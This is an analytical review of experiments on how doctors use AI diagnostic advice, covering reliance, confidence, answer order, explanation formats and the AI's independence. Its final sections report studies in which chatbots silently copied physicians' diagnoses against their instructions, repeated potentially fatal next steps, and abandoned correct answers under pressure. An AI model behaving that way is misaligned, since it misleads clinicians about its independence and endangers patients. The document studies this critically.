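Cabitza and colleagues conclude that doctors err mainly by refusing good advice. Rosbach and colleagues also saw reluctance, but they stress that the AI's estimate sways doctors even when it is wrong. The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if we separate how doctors tend to respond to advice from how often they have the chance to under-rely or over-rely on it, which depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI are.

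Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and, when it disagrees with doctors, they follow a third of its correct advice and a sixth of its wrong advice, roughly as in the pooled experiments. Suppose also that each question has two possible answers and that the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent. The results per 100 cases are then as follows.

| Doctor's accuracy alone | Wrong answers kept despite correct advice | Right answers given up for wrong advice | Change in right answers |
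|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.3 | 2.0 | +8.7 |
| 80% | 10.7 | 2.7 | +2.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 3.2 | −1.8 |

The doctors in every row respond to advice in the same way, but a researcher who tested only the weakest would find ten times as much under-reliance as over-reliance, while one who tested only the strongest would find slightly more over-reliance than under-reliance. Doctors who are right at least 90% of the time would do better without this AI unless they became more selective about when to follow it.

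*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts needed to make this separation with real doctors. Twenty-two endoscopists watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can develop into cancer. They judged half the videos first without AI and then with it, and the other half in the reverse order. In the 1,034 decisions that the paper breaks down, the endoscopists were right 69% of the time without AI, and the AI was right 85% of the time.

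The endoscopists kept a wrong answer 154 of the 240 times the AI correctly contradicted them, and gave up a right answer 20 of the 70 times it wrongly contradicted them. They therefore followed 36% of the correct advice and 29% of the wrong advice, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts among them followed 28% of both, although they received contradictory wrong advice only 18 times. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't explain why they had ignored the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

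With AI, the endoscopists' accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, but their errors became more like the AI's. On the cases the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 45% to 36%. The counts imply that the correlation between their errors and the AI's rose from 0.21 to 0.37. This clear loss of independence accompanied over-reliance on the AI in only 20 decisions, about 2% of the total. It happened partly because the endoscopists corrected many of their errors on cases the AI got right, so a larger proportion of their remaining errors were ones the AI also made.

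The same separation is possible, at least roughly, for several of the other experiments.

| Experiment | AI's accuracy | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | about 14% | about 11% | +1.0 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | about 78% | about 12% | +9.4 |
| Barrett's oesophagus | 85% | 36% | 29% | +5.8 |
| Ear images | 95% | about 85% | 25% to 33% | +26.0 |

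The orthopaedic specialists who read the spinal X-rays were more accurate than the AI on average, but they still gained over 9 points from it because they took most of its good advice and little of its bad advice. The radiologists who read the knee scans ignored nearly all of the AI's advice and gained almost nothing. It would be useful to know how the specialists told good advice from bad, but there were only seven of them reading 12 images each, so the result may not hold up.

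With the ear images, doctors clearly lost more accuracy by sticking to their own diagnoses too often than by deferring to the AI too often. Professors adopted 66% of the advice that contradicted them, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. The professors had been the most accurate alone, at 79%, but with AI they reached only 90%, while the senior residents went from 65% to 94%. When professors rejected the AI's advice, they were right 42% of the time, compared with 17% for junior residents, so they were better at choosing when to reject it but still wrong more often than right. These figures make the AI look somewhat better than it is, because Yi and colleagues used only images on which two specialists had agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. The doctors may also have improved with practice in the three months between readings.

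Expertise seems to make doctors less likely to change their diagnoses, whether the AI is right or wrong. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, senior radiologists changed 21% of their brain-scan diagnoses after seeing answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, and junior radiologists changed 30%. About four in five changes were improvements. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, likewise reports that experts and self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Changing fewer diagnoses helps experts avoid the AI's mistakes, but it also makes them miss some of its correct answers, as the professors did.

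Doctors have more to gain from an AI's advice on tasks where they are often wrong to begin with. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians diagnosing rare bone and joint diseases were wrong on just over half of 1,680 attempts. With a language model's help, they corrected 435 errors and changed none of their 808 right answers to wrong ones. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, residents looking for fractures in children had less to gain because they were already right for about 87% of patients. The AI's advice led them to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and change 1.5% from right to wrong.

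Doctors' reluctance doesn't appear to come from a dislike of machines. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, 283 palliative-care clinicians estimated patients' chances of surviving two weeks, saw a second estimate and gave a final one. The second estimate always came from the same prognostic model, but some clinicians believed it came from a colleague. Those who believed it came from an algorithm gave it 0.12 more weight than the others did, about the same difference as Logg and colleagues found with the general public.

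### Confidence rises whether or not the answer improves

AI advice changes doctors' confidence more often than their diagnoses. The residents who read mammograms for Cîrlig and colleagues changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, about twice as often as they changed the category. Their confidence rose more often than it fell. In the experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, confidence rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, even though the AI contradicted more than a quarter of first diagnoses. It rose least, by 0.7 points, for the spinal X-rays, where accuracy improved most. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5, and those who felt more confident with the AI also moved further toward its estimates. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 96% to 97% of clinicians agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident.

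Some of this increase is justified. If a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time on a two-option question and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, that figure falls to 87%. A doctor who assumes the AI's errors are independent of their own will therefore become too confident when the two tend to make the same mistakes.

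Confidence can also rise after a change for the worse. When the endoscopists corrected a mistake, their confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 9. When they replaced a right answer with a wrong one, it rose from 2.8 to 3.8. There were only 31 of these changes for the worse, so the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign in the ratings that the endoscopists felt uneasy about them. In three earlier studies mentioned in the review of past research, wrong advice made users less confident in two but not in the third.

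The AI's influence is harder to detect when it agrees with the doctor, because the doctor's answer doesn't change. *What's the Difference?* (2026), which concerns people using AI to diagnose themselves, summarises earlier experiments in which advice close to a person's own estimate made them more confident but barely changed the estimate. The gain in confidence shrank as the advice got further from the estimate. An AI that repeated a doctor's mistake would make the doctor more confident in the same way. Endoscopists who were wrong at first were still wrong after seeing the AI's answer in 79 of 84 cases (94%) when the AI was also wrong, compared with 64% when it was right. No group took a second look without the AI, so we can't tell how many of the 79 errors the endoscopists would have caught on their own.

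The wording around the advice can affect both accuracy and confidence. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose ten written cases, see a diagnosis from GPT-5.2 and revise their own if the two differed. One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the outcome, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. Physicians in a third group were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and a control group received none of these messages.

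| Message | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 50% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at each disagreement | 72% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no detectable difference. Sharing responsibility equally left their confidence poorly matched to their accuracy. It may also have lowered their accuracy, though that drop could be due to chance. The reminders improved both accuracy and how well confidence matched it. Each group had only 24 physicians, and all four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the advice. Physicians who shared responsibility and those who received reminders changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the control group. The 22-point difference in their final accuracy must therefore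 come from which diagnoses they changed.

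## Does it matter who goes first, and how the advice is shown?

Most of the doctors in these experiments gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which researchers call a human-first workflow. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes the AI-first order, in which the software shows its answer at the start, as the most common in practice. Several experiments have tested whether making people answer first protects their independence.

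### How an early answer pulls on a later one

Order matters because anchoring keeps people close to an answer they have already seen or given. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer before judging the scan tends to stay close to that answer, while one who judges the scan first tends to stay close to their own. If people weighed evidence perfectly, order would make no difference, because the radiologist ends up with the same information either way.

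When the AI answers first, its answer can change where people look and how they interpret what they see. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that a user who sees "irregular border" in a program's output may then reinterpret an ambiguous edge as irregular. The user has still examined the photograph and may sincerely believe they reached the conclusion themselves.

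In a human-first workflow, the anchor is the person's own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons from earlier research why people might defend that answer. People dislike wasting effort already spent, look for evidence that they were right, and feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improved the outcome. Reopening a finished case is also extra work.

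We should therefore expect people who answer before seeing the AI's advice to follow less of it, both good and bad. That makes them more accurate only if enough of the advice they reject is wrong.

### Direct tests of the order

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the timing of AI advice matters with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each dog's X-rays showed. An AI model estimated how likely each finding was, and a red triangle appeared next to any that it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight saw it only after marking their own findings, which they could then change.

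The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the human-first group. The gap looks small because about 93% of the findings were absent, and radiologists and the AI usually agreed about those. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group marked it as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the human-first group.

The 60% threshold allows a sharper test, because a finding that the AI rates at 59% should look much like one it rates at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist marked the finding by an estimated 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the human-first group. The human-first radiologists gave nearly all their answers before seeing any triangles, so most of their 11-point increase must reflect real differences between the findings. The 13-point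 difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of how much an early triangle swayed people. The effect came mostly from minor findings. When a flagged finding could threaten the animal's life, the two groups marked it at almost the same rate (67% and 65%).

The AI-first radiologists followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the findings that radiologists rarely disagree about, where the correct answer is most certain. When the AI was right about these, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the human-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If the AI was wrong on 6% of these findings, as it was overall, the correlation between the radiologists' errors and the AI's was about 0.34 in the AI-first group and 0.25 in the human-first group. With groups this small, that difference could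 be due to chance. The AI-first radiologists also agreed more with one another, as we would expect of people who share an adviser.

The human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. In the experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, clinicians switched in 28% of disagreements. The human-first and AI-first groups both averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first didn't take longer. But the human-first group found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group.

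Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test and found no detectable difference in final accuracy between the two orders. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles and 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. The human-first participants answered alone and then again with the AI's suggestion, while the AI-first participants answered with the suggestion and then again after it had disappeared. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by no more than half a percentage point for the public and two points for the doctors, though the doctors' result doesn't rule out a true difference of several points.

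Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong. Showing the AI's advice first raised their share by an average of 8 percentage points among the public, an increase that could be due to chance, and by 19 points among doctors who saw explanations written by a language model. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia University), Xu calls this deference a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

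The count is a crude measure of influence, especially for the doctors. Without AI, their first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and each doctor saw two or three cases that the AI got wrong. If those cases were as hard as the rest, about three quarters of the doctors would have missed all of them without advice. The experiment also had eight combinations of order and display, with about 19 doctors in each, so 19 percentage points is three or four doctors.

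Experiments with members of the public mostly favour answering first when the advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), Spanish volunteers judged defendants' guilt from witness statements with help from a fictitious AI. Its wrong assessments lowered accuracy more when volunteers saw them before making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice were more accurate and followed it less, though it still swayed some of them. However, an earlier online experiment by Fogliato and colleagues detected no difference between the two orders.

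### A trial that favoured the AI-first order

The best evidence for showing the AI's answer first comes from *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first wrote their answers with help from conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases, and then consulted the AI.

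The AI-first physicians scored 85% on average and the human-first physicians 82%, compared with 75% for conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient, but that estimate is also imprecise (1.1 to 16 points).

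The 75% is the human-first group's average score before they consulted the AI, not the score of a separate control group. Their 7-point improvement therefore includes anything they gained from taking a second look. The AI-first group's 10-point advantage comes from comparing two different groups of people, who may not have been equally good to begin with.

Everett and colleagues report the AI's score on its own as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 87% is probably the mean and the 90% a rounded median. All three are far above the score of physicians with conventional resources, so physicians who deferred more to the AI would tend to score higher. They did not report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, which is where we would expect answering first to help. The human-first group may also have received less useful advice, because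 the AI tended to echo the diagnoses physicians had typed in.

These physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists. Fourteen of the human-first physicians never asked the AI a follow-up question, but all 14 still changed something after reading its analysis. The display is one likely reason. The program listed each diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and gave arguments for and against it. The physician then had to revise or keep their original answers. The veterinary radiologists had to look for triangles in a list of 33 findings they had just finished. People who have already answered may resist advice less when they can clearly see where it disagrees with them.

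### Wrong advice from the start

Other experiments gave people wrong advice at the start but didn't test having them answer first. They show how much harm the advice can do, but not how much of that harm answering first would have prevented.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong, and that less experienced radiologists were more susceptible. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as early signals that need confirmation, since they don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

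Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, where radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Kim and colleagues first showed them five correct detections to build their trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. In half of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. The table shows how the radiologists judged these structures, with 30 readings in each row.

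| Readers | Rated "certainly absent", no AI | Rated "certainly absent", with AI | Follow-up MRIs recommended, no AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents new to neuroradiology | 63% | 23% | 9 → 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 60% | 47% | 7 → 9 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% | 8 → 6 |

The residents also gained the most from correct marks. They found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the more experienced groups found nearly all of them either way. Each group had only three people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the residents, who most needed the AI's help, were also the easiest to mislead. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the public. Deferential participants had been right 66% of the time before they saw any advice, compared with 73% for the others.

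Radiologists' experience may protect patients less in practice than it did in the experiment. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up whenever the AI flagged something, even if they doubted it, because they feared legal consequences. False alarms would also be common. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, and according to figures cited by Kim and colleagues, typical AI systems detect 91% of aneurysms and wrongly flag 16.5% of healthy patients. In 1,000 scans, such a system would flag about 18 patients with an aneurysm and 162 without one.

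Early advice can also change what evidence people collect. Vinas and colleagues asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictional patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether that patient recovered. The labels did not predict the drug's effect, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The correct effectiveness rating was therefore 50 out of 100 for both groups, but the doctors gave the drug 69.5 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

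In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 47.2 for the others, although the correct rating for both was 0.

The doctors' own choices made the mistake harder to notice. In the second experiment, they treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. A typical doctor would therefore have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 8 in the second, which seems to confirm the labels. To discover that the drug was useless, the doctor had to notice that about 5 of 7 untreated patients in the first group and 13 of 19 in the second had also recovered.

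The AI can explain the 20-point difference between the two labels, but probably not the doctors' belief that the drug worked at all. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and the experiments had no comparison group without labels. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that it can be sensible to trust a classification system when the disease is unfamiliar. They had not told the doctors whether anyone had tested the AI. Asking the doctors for their own answers first would have helped little here, because only the labels distinguished the patients.

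### One recommendation or several options

Less direct advice might leave more of the judgment to the person. A program could list several reasonable treatments or only warn against bad ones. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical-care physicians. The physicians had to decide how much fluid to give for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

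Each case offered 14 to 16 combinations of these treatments. Five specialists had rated every combination without seeing the AI's advice, and Sivaraman and colleagues counted a choice as optimal if it received the top rating for that case. They deliberately picked complex cases. In records of 6,928 past patients, their AI's recommendations had looked better overall than clinicians' treatment choices, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice and also decided one randomly chosen case without AI.

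| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did better than those who saw options to avoid, which was the only clear difference between the formats. No format led to decisions that differed significantly from unaided ones. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077), so it may have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

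Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to what they call advice adaptation, in which a physician moves toward a recommendation without fully accepting it. For example, if the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician might give the fluid but also start one vasopressor. They call this choice "adjacent" because it matches the recommendation on one treatment and is one step away on the other. This kind of choice resembles the compromises people make between two numerical estimates. A study that recorded only whether physicians accepted the advice would count it as a rejection.

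When the recommendation was poor, physicians made adjacent choices 39% of the time, compared with 26% without AI. When it was good, they did so 21% of the time, compared with 49% without AI. The increase with poor recommendations could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is clear. The physicians were less discerning about whether to accept a recommendation outright. They chose the exact treatment it named 27% of the time, up from 8% without AI, and this increase was not detectably larger when the recommendation was good.

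Adaptation probably worked because, when the AI recommended a poor treatment, an adjacent treatment was much more likely to be optimal than one further away. With only six cases, this depends heavily on how close the best treatments happened to be to the AI's recommendations. If the recommendations had been further off, moving partway toward them could have done harm. The physicians also didn't record first answers, so the evidence for adaptation comes from comparing groups of decisions and can't show how any one physician's plan changed.

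The less direct formats still influenced physicians, but not helpfully. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose one of them 39% of the time, compared with 16% without AI, and whether the list was good or poor made no detectable difference. When a list of options to avoid included good treatments, physicians chose the listed treatments only 4% of the time, down from 16%. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that the lists took attention away from the patient, while a single recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

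### Does an explanation help people catch mistakes?

Xu and colleagues also varied the explanation shown with the AI's answer. Some participants saw only the answer and the AI's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that affected the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how the advice changed the public's accuracy, in percentage points.

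| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They still gave the best overall result because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. By these figures, an explanation would do better than a bare answer if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, but it would also make people's errors more like the AI's. The explanations came from a model that had to justify another model's answer even when that answer was wrong, so they gave readers reasons to believe a mistake and little help in finding it.

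The primary care doctors gained 18 points from written explanations and 26 from bare answers, although this difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely lowered their accuracy, but few of their answers were right to begin with. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people use it to form their opinion. If so, explanations should be most dangerous when they appear before a doctor has formed a view, which would fit the rise in deferential doctors in the AI-first group.

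Step-by-step explanations did improve radiologists' diagnoses in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). Radiologists were 7.2% more accurate when the model showed its reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than when it compared several possible diagnoses. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians spot and correct the model's errors. Reasoning that leads to an answer may reveal a faulty step that a justification written afterwards could leave out. As in the sepsis experiment, offering several possibilities was no better than giving one.

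A better layout may also explain why the AI helped the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial. In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases and found almost no benefit. Physicians averaged 76% with the model and 74% without it. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their program's structured comparison of the two analyses. But their physicians were also more familiar with AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. And because the 75% baseline came from first answers, their human-first group could have improved just by taking a second look, which the earlier trial's control group didn't get.

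### What an answer-first rule gains and costs

The veterinary study gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If the AI is wrong on 60 of 1,000 findings, AI-first radiologists would repeat about 23 of its errors and human-first radiologists about 20. But the human-first radiologists would also make about 19 more mistakes on the 940 findings the AI got right. Answering first would therefore help radiologists avoid repeating two or three of the AI's errors but increase total errors by about 16. These numbers are uncertain because so few radiologists took part, but based on them, human-first would be more accurate only if the AI were right less than two thirds of the time.

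A hospital that wants the most accurate diagnosis from one doctor may therefore do better to show a reliable AI's answer first. If the doctor's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the hospital has more reason to ask for the doctor's answer before showing the AI's, although the gain is small, from 62% to 66% of mistakes caught.

Much of the harm from answering first comes from people ignoring good advice afterwards, and a hospital could reduce it by drawing attention to disagreements. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to explain in writing why they disagree with a confident AI, or getting a second radiologist's opinion. People who answer first may not ask for a second opinion themselves. When radiologists who answered first marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the AI's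 answer first. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who had answered first also got a reminder at each disagreement, and these reminders improved accuracy.

A first answer is also useful in itself, because the AI's advice on that case cannot have influenced it. But people have to take it seriously, and someone who knows the AI's answer is coming might rush. The veterinary radiologists don't seem to have rushed, since they often spent little time on an image after the AI's output appeared. A hospital that saves first answers can measure how often its doctors abandon correct diagnoses to follow wrong advice. It can also combine the doctor's first answer with the AI's, rather than relying on the doctor to weigh the two.

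## Is the AI's opinion independent of the person who asks for it?

A doctor who records an answer first, so that the AI can't influence it, can still influence the AI's answer. This hardly matters with most image-reading software, which receives only the scan. But a doctor using a chatbot can describe the case, name a diagnosis and ask whether it is right. If the chatbot echoes the diagnosis, its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

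### Telling an AI to ignore the doctor's answer

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the human-first workflow pasted each case into the chatbot along with their own answers, which included three possible diagnoses. The chatbot had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. The researchers took a random sample of 58 cases, half from each workflow, and compared the AI's supposedly independent analysis with physicians' initial answers.

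| What the AI's analysis contained | AI had not seen the answers (AI-first) | AI had seen the answers (human-first) |
|---|---|---|
| All of a physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of a physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The AI-first physicians had no initial diagnoses to compare, so Everett and colleagues used the human-first physicians' initial answers for both columns. The 3% is therefore how often the AI came up with all three of a physician's diagnoses without having seen them, so it is a suitable baseline for the 48%.

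The percentages correspond to about 1 case in 29 and 14 in 29. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the researchers planned the comparison only after the trial, and it covered just two of the six cases. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and still add two of its own, which means the overlap shows that it copied but not that it left out better diagnoses.

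Some of the same researchers later ran a larger test, reported in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They gave GPT-4o the trial's cases many times, with and without the physicians' real answers, and again instructed it not to mimic the physician. At least three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in 8% of the model's lists when the prompt contained only the case, and in 79% when it also contained the physician's answers.

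Lopez and colleagues distinguish this silent copying from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users. A physician can discount open flattery, but when the AI presents a list as its own analysis, the physician can't tell which items it would have included anyway.

### What an echo does to agreement

Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, an AI is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 71 cases out of 100 and are both wrong on 3 of those, so when they agree, they are wrong 4.2% of the time. Now suppose the AI sees the doctor's answer first and adopts it in 30% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed.

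| Out of 100 cases | Independent AI | Echoing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 71.6 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8.1 |
| Only the doctor right | 12 | 8.4 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 11.9 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 4.2% | 10.2% |

With the echoing, the doctor and the AI are wrong in 10.2% of the cases where they agree. A doctor who doesn't know about the echoing will think the risk of error is less than half that.

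A test of the AI's accuracy would barely reveal the problem, because some of the answers it adopts are right and its accuracy falls only from 85% to 83.5%. But it now contradicts 11.9 of the doctor's 20 mistakes instead of 17, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.32. A second doctor who was right only 80% of the time but judged the cases independently would be a better check than this AI, because they would contradict 16 of the 20 mistakes.

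### When the doctor's list is wrong

In their main experiment, Lopez and colleagues tested 21 versions of eight AI models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the versions differed in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each version saw each case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and with a flawed set of diagnoses and next steps. To make the flawed set, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

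Seeing the expert's list made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the correct diagnosis in their own. Some of this gain must come from copying, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, but the experiment can't separate copying from better reasoning. The flawed list left out the correct diagnosis without arguing against it, and this led many models to leave it out too. On average, the models became 5.4 points less likely to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning showed no drop.

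The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated how much harm each flawed next step could do, and the researchers counted a step as repeated if it appeared in any of a model's 20 attempts at the case. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could have caused a patient's death, and the average across all versions was 32%. There were only about 27 such steps, judging from the percentages. These figures also include steps a model might have suggested anyway. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 31% to 39% of the less dangerous steps, even though seeing the flawed list barely increased its overlap with that list.

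Several remedies helped. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the attempts cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the expert's helpful steps. Another remedy was to add a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the doctor's input. The flawed list alone reduced the share of GPT-5's answers that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the statement eliminated the loss for GPT-5 and the two other models tested, and the models still benefited from the expert's list.

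A doctor who is confidently wrong would not write such a sentence, so the software would have to add it every time, as the researchers did. The sentence also worked less well against the most dangerous suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps without extra prompting and between 37% and 52% with the prompts the researchers tried.

### Abandoning a correct answer

An AI may abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 800 medical questions, chosen because three leading models had all answered them correctly. After a model answered, a simulated user challenged it three times without offering new evidence about the case. The table shows how often GPT-4o had abandoned a correct answer after all three challenges.

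| Type of pressure | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16% |
| Warnings that another answer is safer | 58% |
| Plausible but false medical arguments | 63% |
| Insistence by a senior doctor | 96% |

GPT-4o abandoned about 58% of its correct answers on average. The least resistant model, Llama-3.1-8B, abandoned 98%, and the most resistant model abandoned 8%. Greater medical knowledge didn't reliably make a model more resistant, since GPT-4o had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models.

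A single challenge has a much smaller effect. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models. The models endorsed a false claim 2.5% of the time when it came with the question, and gave in 7.0% of the time when the user raised it only after a correct answer. That second rate ranged from 0.4% to 14.1% across models. The model with the lowest rate, GPT-OSS-120B, also judged all five models' answers, including its own, although its verdicts closely matched those of two human raters on a sample.

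Ping and colleagues found that models gave in to a later challenge 9.0% of the time when the user claimed to be a physician, compared with 5.1% for a layperson. Invented sources made a false claim more persuasive when they came with the question, but less persuasive when they came afterwards. Two of the models devoted more of their written reasoning to examining the user's evidence when it came after their first answer. Even with the verified answer in their instructions, models still gave in to later challenges 6.3% of the time, down from 7.8%.

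These rates can replace the assumed 30% in the example. If the AI adopts the doctor's answer in 2.5% of the cases where they would have differed, the answer they agree on is wrong about 5% of the time. At 58%, it is wrong about 15% of the time. Both error rates assume that the AI adopts the doctor's answer as often when the doctor is right as when the doctor is wrong.

An AI that never changed its answer would avoid this problem but would also reject valid corrections. Lopez and colleagues measured both problems by having a simulated clinician argue for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect one when the model was right.

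| Model | Dropped a wrong diagnosis for the correct one | Dropped the correct diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% | 6% |

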